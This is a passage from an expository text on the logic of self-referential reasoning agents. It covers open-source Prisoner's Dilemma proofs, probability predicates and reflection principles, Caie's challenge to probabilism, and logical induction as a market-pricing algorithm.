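Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of up to k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that he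 asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k). By the theorem, the copies therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Löb's theorem produces the better outcome here, although it is an obstacle for an agent that wants to rely on its successor's proofs.

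Line 2 depends on how long a proof PA needs to show that a proof of a given length exists. Critch's theorem allows the length PA needs to grow at any computable rate, and Critch thought it reasonable to expect linear growth in practical systems. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed linear growth in a 2022 paper.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption with a theorem. They worked in PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect". If φ has a proof of m symbols, their theory proves □ₘφ with a proof whose length is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in m. They checked this in the proof assistant Lean, using about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code.

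A polynomial is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and any polynomial in that length is less than k once k is large enough. But k may have to be very large. If the proof had just log₂ k symbols and its length were raised to the 16th power, the result would fit within k symbols only once k exceeded about 3 × 10^32. The theorem guarantees that the copies cooperate for some large limit, but not for a limit small enough for a real computer to search.

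Duclaux and colleagues also found cases that their methods can't settle. They describe a program that searches for a proof, of up to k symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. In a sound theory no such proof exists, so the program defects, but this fact has no proof within k symbols. Proving that a search has failed can therefore take more symbols than the search allowed. The outcomes of some of their games depend on how many more symbols are needed, which they trace to the open question of whether a theory like theirs can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

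The table compares the main theories so far, assuming that each is consistent.

| Theory | What it can prove about computations | What it can prove about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | Facts that need only addition, such as the value of the 8-bit counter at any step; it can't describe programs in general | Nothing, because it can't describe its own proofs |
| Willard's theories with addition and tableau proofs | The result of any particular finite run; as axioms, PA's theorems that programs never halt; not that a program that writes its input twice always finishes | That no tableau derives a contradiction from its axioms |
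| Robinson arithmetic (Q) | Every true statement that a program halts; few general claims | That any particular number is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | General claims that follow by induction, including that many programs never halt or always finish | The consistency of each finite fragment; Con(n) for each n, with proofs of polynomial length; not its own consistency |
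| Set theory (ZFC) | Everything PA proves, and also that a search for a contradiction in PA never succeeds | The same kinds of claims as PA proves about itself; not its own consistency |

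## Writing probability in the language

A program can seldom prove what its environment will do, but it may be able to prove that something is likely. Take the claim that bit 9 will hold 1 at step 1001 with probability at least 9/10. A formal language can express it in three ways:

| Form | Formula | What has the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Function | P_μ(A) ≥ 9/10 | A, the set of possible histories in which the bit is 1 |
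| Operator | P(s_9(1001) = '1') ≥ 9/10 | the formula inside the brackets |
| Predicate | Pr(⌜s_9(1001) = '1'⌝) ≥ 9/10 | the code of the formula |

The formulas look much the same, but only the predicate by itself lets a sentence mention its own probability.

### Expected values as sums of fractions

The symbols E_μ and P_μ in the Gödel machine's language are functions. They abbreviate ordinary arithmetic when the machine has a fixed number of steps left and all the probabilities are fractions.

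Suppose a machine has ten steps left, and its environment is one of two programs, e₁ with probability 2/3 or e₂ with probability 1/3. The machine compares its current program with a new one:

| | Reward in e₁ | Reward in e₂ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 4 | 1 | 2/3·4 + 1/3·1 = 3 |
| New program | 2 | 7 | 2/3·2 + 1/3·7 = 11/3 |

PA has no fractions, but multiplying both expected rewards by 3 removes them. Let Total(e,p,n) be the formula for "program p earns n in environment e over the next ten steps", which the beta function makes possible. The claim that the new program is better is then

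∃a∃b∃c∃d ( Total(e₁,new,a) ∧ Total(e₂,new,b) ∧ Total(e₁,old,c) ∧ Total(e₂,old,d) ∧ 2·a + b > 2·c + d )

Even Q proves this, because computing the four totals is a finite calculation and 11 is greater than 9. If the environment also tosses coins, the sum has more terms because there are more histories. Conditional probabilities don't need division either. If B is possible, "A has probability at least 9/10 given B" becomes 10·P(A and B) ≥ 9·P(B).

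Schmidhuber also allows for a machine that is given only a set M containing μ, rather than μ itself. M could be as broad as all computable distributions. A useful theorem then has to hold for every μ in M. In the example, the new program is better whenever e₁ has a probability below 3/4. If M contains only distributions that give e₁ a probability of at most 0.7, the machine can prove that it should switch. If M also contains a distribution that gives e₁ a probability of 0.8, the expected rewards under that distribution are 3.4 for the current program and 3 for the new one, so the new program is not better for every μ in M.

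### Why the function is safe

Replacing P_μ with its definition turns any proof that uses the symbol into a proof in ordinary arithmetic, so adding the symbol can't introduce a contradiction.

The diagonal lemma still supplies a sentence D equivalent to "the event with code ⌜D⌝ has probability below 1/2". But D is not one of the event descriptions that P_μ covers, so P_μ assigns it no probability. Extending P_μ to every sentence by adding up the probabilities of the histories in which that sentence is true would require a truth predicate for the whole language, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

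A program can also try to make the function's value wrong by how it behaves. Suppose it calculates the probability that bit 9 will hold 1 at step 1001, then writes 1 there if the answer is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If it got the correct answer in time, what it wrote would make that answer incorrect. So the program can't finish the calculation correctly before step 1001. The probability still has a definite value, but the program computes it too late or not at all.

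### Probability as an operator

Halpern, in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, distinguishes two kinds of claim. "More than 75% of all birds fly" is about choosing a bird at random. "The probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" is about one particular bird, and its probabilities are assigned to possible worlds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives an example that involves both a proportion and a probability. A vase holds four white marbles, four black ones and a ninth that is equally likely to be white or black. The probability that the ninth marble is black is 1/2, but the proportion of black marbles in the vase is either 4/9 or 5/9. In a computer's memory, the same distinction holds between the proportion of bits that are 1 and the probability that bit 9 is 1.

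Operators can be nested. The encyclopedia describes a machine with two buttons, a and b, whose effects are partly random. Suppose a lamp on the machine is lit. Pressing a leaves it lit but puts the machine in one of two states with equal probability. Pressing b then turns the lamp off with probability 1/2 in one state and 3/4 in the other. Before anyone presses anything, the formula

P_a(P_b(the lamp is off) = 1/2) = 1/2

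is true.

Nesting probability operators does not produce self-reference, because each operator needs a formula after it. If y stands for a number, P(y) < 1/2 is ungrammatical, just as Ky was for knowledge. The restriction also excludes harmless claims. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief". This means Annie is certain that Billy gives some sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and expressing "some sentence" requires a variable that ranges over sentences.

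Without quantifiers, these logics are decidable. *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic* reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether formulas comparing weighted sums of probabilities can all be true together. This makes the problem as hard as any whose solutions are easy to check.

Quantifiers make reasoning about probability much harder. Ordinary first-order logic is undecidable, but a program can still list its valid formulas (those true under every interpretation) by searching through proofs. Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern showed that no program can list the valid formulas of their probability logics. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) explains that a single two-place predicate, such as "x is larger than y", is enough to make such a list impossible when the probabilities concern random choices. A one-place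 predicate is enough when they concern possible worlds.

These logics are hard because their formulas can use probabilities to represent the natural numbers. A formula can express that one event is half as probable as another by splitting the more probable event into two equally probable parts. A series of events, each half as probable as the one before, can then represent 0, 1, 2 and so on. Speranski and Grefenshtein use this method to show that the logics remain just as hard when formulas can't add or multiply probabilities.

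For a program that reasons by proof, this means that no list of axioms and rules yields every valid formula about probability. The program can still use correct axioms, and a Gödel machine already has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Abadi and Halpern also showed that the logics become decidable when the number of objects has a fixed limit, as the number of bits in a finite memory does.

### When the probabilities are the machine's own beliefs

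*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes probabilities inside sentences from probabilities on sentences. The ten-step example had probabilities inside sentences that were themselves either true or false. A machine's degrees of belief are probabilities on sentences, which can be about mathematics as well as events.

An ideal reasoner would give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence it could refute. No program can do this, even for Q. Suppose a program f did. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that Q proves equivalent to "f gives D a probability below 1/2". Since f is computable, Q proves or refutes that the probability is below 1/2. If it is, Q proves D, so f should have given D probability 1. If it isn't, Q refutes D, so f should have given D probability 0.

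Degrees of belief can also be about themselves. Campbell-Moore's main example is the sentence

π: the probability of π is less than 1/2

If a machine stores its probabilities in memory, π can be an ordinary sentence about hardware, such as "the number in bits 801 to 864 at step 1001 is below 1/2", as long as those bits hold the machine's probability for that same sentence. Writing probability as an operator does not prevent this, because a machine that knows its own code can replace the operator with a formula about memory, as it can for knowledge.

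This can happen by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, who denies having a high credence, or degree of belief, in anything the election's winner says that day. If Smith wins, the remark applies to itself.

### Axioms for a probability predicate

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, give a theory in which every sentence can have a probability, including sentences about probability. They start with a standard theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, and add a symbol Pr with these principles (leaving out the corner quotes):

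| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ 1 | a sentence has only one probability, between 0 and 1 |
| Pr(φ) = 1 ↔ φ, if φ doesn't contain Pr | all mathematical truths are certain |
| Pr(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ Pr(φ) and Pr(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ Pr(ψ) | "φ or ψ" is at least as probable as either part |
| Pr(φ ∨ ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ ∧ ψ) | the usual law of addition |
| Pr(¬φ) = 1 − Pr(φ) | the usual law of negation |
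| after proving φ, one may infer Pr(φ) = 1 | theorems are certain |

The second principle requires Goldbach's conjecture to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theory therefore describes a reasoner with no doubts about mathematics. Only sentences that contain Pr, or empirical terms one might add to the language, can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

The table leaves out factivity, the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Together with the rule in the last row, factivity would bring back the Kaplan–Montague contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues think it is reasonable to give up factivity, since one can be certain of something false. They also point out that some philosophers want to reserve probability 1 for necessary truths, which would imply factivity and so conflict with the rule.

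### Being certain that one is certain

It seems natural that a machine that is certain of something should also be certain that it is certain. Let C(φ) abbreviate Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1. The principle is then C(φ) → C(C(φ)). Adding it as an axiom leads to a contradiction:

1. λ ↔ ¬C(λ) (diagonal lemma)
2. C(C(λ) → ¬λ) (line 1 implies C(λ) → ¬λ, and theorems are certain)
3. C(C(λ)) → C(¬λ) (from 2, because what follows with certainty from something certain is certain)
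4. C(λ) → C(C(λ)) (the new principle)
5. C(λ) → C(¬λ) (from 3 and 4)
6. ¬C(λ) (from 5, because λ and ¬λ can't both have probability 1)
7. λ (from 1 and 6)
8. C(λ) (from 7, because theorems are certain)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Line 8 applies the rule to a theorem that depends on the new principle, so the argument works only if the machine is certain of the principle. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the principle could still happen to be true of the machine's probabilities.

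They examined four principles of this kind, adding each to the theory separately:

| Principle | Can the theory have it as an axiom? |
|---|---|
| C(φ) → C(C(φ)) | No |
| C(C(φ)) → C(φ) | Yes |
| ¬C(φ) → C(¬C(φ)) | No |
| C(¬C(φ)) → ¬C(φ) | No |

So a machine can assume that it is right whenever it is certain that it is certain of a statement, but it cannot assume that it is right whenever it is certain that it is uncertain of one.

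A related principle of self-trust fails, although Bas van Fraassen called it uncontroversial. The principle is that φ has probability a, given that one's own probability for φ is a. If λ has probability 1, then λ is false, so given C(λ), the statement that λ has probability 1, the probability of λ is 0 instead of 1. The principle can therefore hold only if C(λ) has probability 0. But ¬λ is equivalent to C(λ), so ¬λ would also have probability 0, and λ would have probability 1. The theory would then have proved C(λ), and by the rule C(λ) would have probability 1 as well as 0.

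Van Fraassen's better-known version concerns trust in one's later probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues show that if a reasoner obeys this version and its probabilities stay the same between now and some later time, the reasoner can't be certain that they will. This would be awkward for a program that plans to keep its beliefs unchanged.

### Theorems and certainty

For each of its theorems, the theory proves that the theorem has probability 1. But Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent extension of their theory can prove the general statement "everything this theory proves has probability 1". This statement looks weaker than the trust that Löb's theorem excludes, because probability 1 doesn't guarantee truth.

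If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that all its theorems have probability 1. The theory refutes 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it also proved that every theorem has probability 1, it could conclude that 0 = 1 is not a theorem. It would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent theory cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent extension could prove the weaker claim that φ has probability 1 given that φ is provable, as long as "φ is provable" has probability above 0. The same example seems to rule this out. 0 = 1 cannot have probability 1 given any condition with probability above 0, so the theory would have to prove that "0 = 1 is provable" has probability 0. Since "0 = 1 is provable" is a sentence of pure arithmetic, and the theory treats all mathematical truths as certain,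 it could then conclude that 0 = 1 is not provable, which would again prove its own consistency.

### Adding up infinitely many possibilities

The usual mathematical theory of probability also has a law for infinite collections, countable additivity. For sentences about numbers, it takes the form of the Gaifman condition:

Pr(∃x φ(x)) = the limit of Pr(φ(0) ∨ … ∨ φ(n)) as n grows

A machine that is certain its program will eventually crash must then give a probability close to 1 to a crash before some particular step. Without the condition, it could be certain of a crash and also certain, for every n, that the crash won't come within n steps. Campbell-Moore notes that two earlier constructions, one by Hannes Leitgeb and one by Paul Christiano and colleagues, have gaps of this kind.

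Hutter and colleagues show that, even in ordinary mathematics, the Gaifman condition conflicts with giving a positive probability to every sentence that could be true. For example, if PA is consistent, it can't refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", but it does prove of each number that the number isn't the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If the theorems of PA all have probability 1, the Gaifman condition then gives "PA is inconsistent" probability 0.

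When Cieśliński and colleagues add the Gaifman condition to their axioms (and use real numbers, so that limits exist), the theory stays consistent but becomes ω-inconsistent, like the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth. This means that for some property, the theory proves of each number that it has the property, but also proves that some number lacks it. The argument for ω-inconsistency adapts one by McGee about truth.

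Let γ be equivalent to "at least one sentence in the list C(γ), C(C(γ)), C(C(C(γ))), … is false".

1. Suppose γ is false. Then every sentence in the list is true.
2. The first one states that the machine is certain of γ.
3. The others state that the machine is certain of each sentence in the list. By the Gaifman condition, it is then certain that all of them are true together.
4. That is the same as being certain of ¬γ, which is impossible for a machine that is certain of γ.
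5. So γ is true.

The theory can carry out this argument, so it proves γ. Since theorems are certain, it then proves C(γ), C(C(γ)) and every other sentence in the list, one by one, even though γ states that one of them is false.

With the Gaifman condition, the theory is ω-inconsistent, which Cieśliński and colleagues consider almost as bad as a contradiction. Its purely mathematical theorems are all true, so a program could safely use those, but not everything the theory proves about probability. They recommend the version without the condition, which is ω-consistent and proves no new mathematics.

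### Probabilities that are only partly defined

Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's partial truth to probability. Each possible world has a probability distribution over possible worlds, and sentences gain truth values in stages. The probability of a sentence is at least the total weight of the worlds where it is true and at most 1 minus the total weight of the worlds where it is false.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and L is the liar sentence. "The coin lands heads or L" is true in the worlds with heads and undefined in the rest, so its probability is a range from 2/3 to 1. The sentence π has no truth value in any world, so its range is from 0 to 1.

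This helps with Michael Caie's 2013 argument against probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner obeys these laws and is always certain of its own credences. If its credence in π is below 1/2, it is certain of that and therefore of π, so its credence in π is 1, which is a contradiction. If its credence in π is 1/2 or more, it is certain of that and therefore certain that π is false, so its credence in π is 0, which is also a contradiction.

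Campbell-Moore replies that the principle about knowing one's credences needs a truth predicate:

If "the probability of φ is at least α" is true, then it has probability 1.

For π, neither "the probability is at least 1/2" nor "the probability is less than 1/2" is true in Kripke's sense, so the principle doesn't apply. Gorbow's reformulation of factivity takes the same approach to knowledge. Campbell-Moore proves that this version of the principle is consistent. The construction also satisfies a suitable form of the Gaifman condition if the distributions over worlds are countably additive.

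A program can use only part of this approach. To capture the construction completely, Campbell-Moore's axioms need an extra rule that infers "every number has this property" from a separate proof for each number. A program can't apply this rule because it would have to check infinitely many proofs.

### Can it be rational to break the laws of probability?

Caie also argued that self-reference undermines the usual arguments for probabilism. One is that credences that break the laws of probability are needlessly inaccurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

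For π, the choice of credence affects which sentence is true:

| Credence in π | Credence in ¬π | Obeys the laws? | True sentence | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | π | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | ¬π | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | ¬π | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | No | ¬π | 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 |

Every pair of credences that adds up to 1 has an inaccuracy of at least 1/2, so the incoherent pair in the last row is more accurate than all of them. In a later paper, Caie raised a similar objection to the argument from calibration. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that a person's credences are calibrated if they match how often claims of each type are true.

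However, someone with the incoherent pair of credences would lose money. They would pay 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if π is true, and 1 for a ticket worth 1 if π is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 0.50 whatever happens. Campbell-Moore raises the conflict with such betting arguments as an objection in a published reply to Caie, according to the reply's summary on PhilPeople. The other objections are that Caie's result depends on the measure of inaccuracy and that Caie's criterion itself leads to failures of introspection.

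Coherent credences don't fully solve the betting problem. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in π would still pay 0.50 for the first ticket, which is worthless because π is false at that credence. If the credence is below 1/2, π is true, and the person would sell the ticket for too little.

*Self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) therefore suggests that an agent should not bet according to its credences in such cases. It also proposes that agents judge the accuracy of other credences using their current ones, instead of using the truth values that adopting the new credences would bring about. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) argues for suspending judgment about sentences like π. A program that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility in effect bets on its probabilities whenever it acts, so it would need exceptions to follow either policy.

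## Approximate knowledge of one's own probabilities

Caie's argument implies that a machine whose probabilities obey the usual laws can't be certain of the exact probability it gives to π, the sentence equivalent to "the probability of π is less than 1/2".

Approximate knowledge causes no such trouble. Suppose the machine gives π a probability of 1/2, but is certain only that this probability lies between 0.499999 and 0.500001. The machine can't tell whether the probability is below 1/2, so it can't tell whether π is true. That makes 1/2 a sensible probability for π.

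In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that probabilities can meet this condition for every sentence at once, with an arbitrarily small error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem rules out a language containing its own truth predicate, but a language can still contain a probability function for its own sentences. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* recounts that the four had spent a week-long workshop proving that one version after another couldn't work.

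### The probabilistic reflection principle

Let P(φ) be the probability that the machine actually gives to φ, and let Pr be a symbol in its language that is supposed to refer to P. Nothing in the grammar connects the two. The reflection principle does so by requiring, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

For example, if the machine gives rain a probability of 0.7, it must be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

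The principle also works in the other direction, with ≤ in place of <. If the machine gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then P(φ) lies in that range. If P(φ) were above b, for example, the machine would give probability 1 to Pr(⌜φ⌝) > b, and so probability 0 to a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b.

With strict inequalities, the reverse direction fails. Let H be equivalent to "the probability of H is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the machine would be certain of that and therefore of H, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) must then be 1, but the machine is certain that P(H) is less than 1. This belief is false, although the error is smaller than any positive fraction. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* uses the same sentence to show that the principle's "if" can't be strengthened to "if and only if".

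The principle forces P(π) to be exactly 1/2. If P(π) were below 1/2, the machine would assign π probability 1, and if P(π) were above 1/2, it would assign π probability 0. The machine assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(⌜π⌝) is within a millionth of 1/2, or within any other positive margin. But it assigns probability only 1/2 to the claim that Pr(⌜π⌝) is below 1/2, because that claim is equivalent to π.

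The machine is certain that Pr(⌜π⌝) is within every ordinary margin of 1/2, but not that it is exactly 1/2. PA's axioms allow extra, infinitely large numbers, and dividing 1 by one of them gives a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction. The machine leaves open that Pr(⌜π⌝) differs from 1/2 by such an amount.

The Gaifman condition would rule this out. Under it, certainty about each margin 1/n would imply certainty about all of them together, and so certainty that Pr(⌜π⌝) is exactly 1/2, which would make P(π) equal to 0. Any distribution that obeys the reflection principle must therefore violate the Gaifman condition, which explains the gap that Campbell-Moore found in this construction.

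### Why such probabilities exist

The proof considers only coherent distributions. A distribution is coherent if it could come from a lottery over structures, with P(φ) as the chance of drawing one in which φ is true. This is equivalent to a few simple conditions:

- all probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and logically equivalent sentences have the same probability
- truths of logic have probability 1
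- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ)

(The draft's list left out the condition on equivalent sentences, as readers of the *Walkthrough* noticed.)

We can turn such a distribution into a lottery by going through all sentences in order and randomly adding each one or its negation to a theory. Suppose P(A) = 0.6, P(A ∧ B) = 0.3 and P(¬A ∧ B) = 0.2. We add A with probability 0.6 and ¬A otherwise. We then add B with its conditional probability, which is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 after A and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 after ¬A, and ¬B otherwise. We skip any sentence that earlier choices have already settled. The finished theory is complete and consistent, and it contains any given φ with probability P(φ).

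Let T be a consistent theory that doesn't mention Pr, such as ZFC if it is consistent, and add the symbol Pr to its language. Let K be the set of coherent distributions that give T's axioms probability 1. For each P in K, let f(P) be the set of distributions in K that give probability 1 to a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. These distributions are correct about P's probabilities, but their own probabilities may be quite different. P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P belongs to f(P).

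The sentence π shows how this can happen:

| Probability that P gives to π | Probability that members of f(P) give to π |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 |

The two columns can agree only at 1/2. If exact knowledge were required, they could never agree. Members of f(P) would be certain that Pr(⌜π⌝) was exactly 1/2, and therefore that π was false, so the middle row would change to 0.

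To handle all sentences at once, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for spaces with infinitely many dimensions (here, one for each sentence). The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P) under these conditions:

1. K is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. A mixture of two lotteries is another lottery, in which a coin toss first decides which of the two to use.
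2. K is non-empty and compact. Compactness means that every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a member of K. This holds because all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the conditions for coherence survive taking limits.
3. f(P) is never empty. In a suitable structure that satisfies T, we can let Pr stand for P itself, since T places no restrictions on Pr. The distribution that gives probability 1 to everything true in this structure belongs to f(P).
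4. f(P) is convex. If two distributions are certain of the same claims, so is any mixture of them.
5. f has a closed graph. That is, if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P).

The fifth condition depends on the inequalities being strict. Suppose a < P(φ) < b. Since the probabilities Pₙ(φ) converge to P(φ), they eventually lie between a and b. From then on, each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, so the limit Q does too.

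With exact knowledge this would fail. If Pₙ(φ) is 1/2 − 1/n, each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is below 1/2, and so does Q. But P(φ) is 1/2, so Q would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is 1/2.

### No program can compute them

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to find it. No program could compute such a P, because a coherent distribution gives probability 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes, and no program can do this even for Q.

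*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far from computable such distributions are. An older framework requires a distribution to give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and to satisfy the Gaifman condition. No such distribution is definable in arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. If a distribution must give probability 1 only to theorems, and the Gaifman condition is dropped, some distributions are definable in arithmetic, but none are computable.

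### Obeying the principle without believing it

A machine that obeys the reflection principle can't be certain that it does. Suppose it were certain that Pr is coherent and obeys the principle. The argument about π would then make the machine certain that Pr(⌜π⌝) is exactly 1/2, and therefore that π is false. But the machine obeys the principle, so it gives π a probability of 1/2, which contradicts its certainty that π is false.

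Let S be the claim that Pr is coherent, gives T's theorems probability 1 and obeys the principle. P can't give S even a small positive probability. Suppose it did, with P(S) = 0.2.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ equivalent to Pr(⌜σ ∧ S⌝) < 0.1.
2. Suppose S is true. If Pr(⌜σ ∧ S⌝) were below 0.1, Pr(⌜σ⌝) would be 1, so Pr(⌜σ ∧ S⌝) would equal Pr(⌜S⌝), which the machine is certain is close to 0.2. If it were above 0.1, Pr(⌜σ⌝) would be 0, and so would Pr(⌜σ ∧ S⌝). So it is exactly 0.1, and σ is false.
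3. The machine therefore gives σ ∧ S probability 0.
4. By the principle, it is then certain that Pr(⌜σ ∧ S⌝) is below 0.1, which is equivalent to σ. So P(σ ∧ S) equals P(S), or 0.2, which contradicts line 3.

A machine therefore cannot start with a little trust in itself and build on it by conditioning on S. A weaker principle requires only that the machine's estimates of its own expectations be correct on average, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For a suitable class of quantities, a distribution can satisfy this principle and also assign probability 1 to the statement that it does.

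### Procrastination with probabilities

The procrastination paradox also arises again. This time, the program waits at step n if it is certain that it will press the button at a later step, and otherwise it presses the button. Let Lₙ be "the program presses the button after step n", and let P obey the reflection principle.

1. Suppose P(Lₙ) is below 1 for some n.
2. Since Lₙ₊₁ implies Lₙ, P(Lₙ₊₁) is also below 1.
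3. By the principle, the program is certain that Pr(⌜Lₙ₊₁⌝) is below 1, and so that it will press the button at step n + 1.
4. So P(Lₙ) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

P(Lₙ) is therefore 1 for every n. The program is always certain that it will press the button later, so it never does.

Discounting later rewards would probably help here too, as the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests. But the post also raises the question of whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts some finite number of steps could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Discounting changes the goal for anyone who thinks it couldn't, however large the number.

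An agent that follows the principle can also choose the worse of two ordinary options. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1", which by the principle has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B always pays 5. If the agent is certain it will choose B, it can still give the sentence a probability above 0.5 given A, because the principle doesn't restrict probabilities conditional on something the agent considers impossible. A then seems worth less than 5, so the agent does choose B.

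### Probabilities as market prices

A coherent distribution is a poor model of a program that is still calculating. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that such a distribution must assign probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes. A real program needs probabilities that it can compute now and improve as it learns more.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that, on each day n, gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which is 0 for all but finitely many sentences. Meanwhile, a slower process lists theorems, and on day n it might list every sentence with a PA proof of at most n characters.

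The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the sentence appeared on the list of theorems, the trader would gain 50 cents on every share, and the total profit would grow without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If φ ∨ ψ is a theorem, a trader can buy ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Together the shares are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences is true.

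A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Its possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that plans its trades in polynomial time can exploit it.

Traders must also respond continuously to prices, meaning a tiny change in price never causes a sudden change in their orders. Otherwise there might be no workable price for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, the market would lose money at any price. A continuous trader might buy one share at 40 cents, buy less as the price rose, and sell one share at 60 cents, so at some price in between it would not trade.

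The algorithm sets its prices by finding a fixed point. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence that a trader wants to buy and lower the price of every sentence it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays unchanged under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit.

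A program can find prices close enough to these by trial and error. The algorithm combines all the traders into one, giving each a budget and including more of them every day. It then chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The prices converge, and their limits form a coherent distribution. Even before they converge, the inductor can learn patterns well ahead of any proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. By day n, the inductor assigns probability near 1 to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if computing that output takes far longer than n days.

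It learns about PA's consistency in a similar way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast f grows, the probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But the probability of "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on the length of proofs, approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1.

Because a logical inductor is a program, arithmetic can describe its prices without a special symbol like Pr. One theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns what it learns from such descriptions. Take any series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time, and consider the claim that on day n the price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents:

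- if the price is inside this range by more than a small margin, the inductor gives the claim a probability close to 1
- if the price is outside the range by more than the margin, it gives the claim a probability close to 0

Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing near the ends of the range, which is how the inductor avoids contradictions like the one about π.

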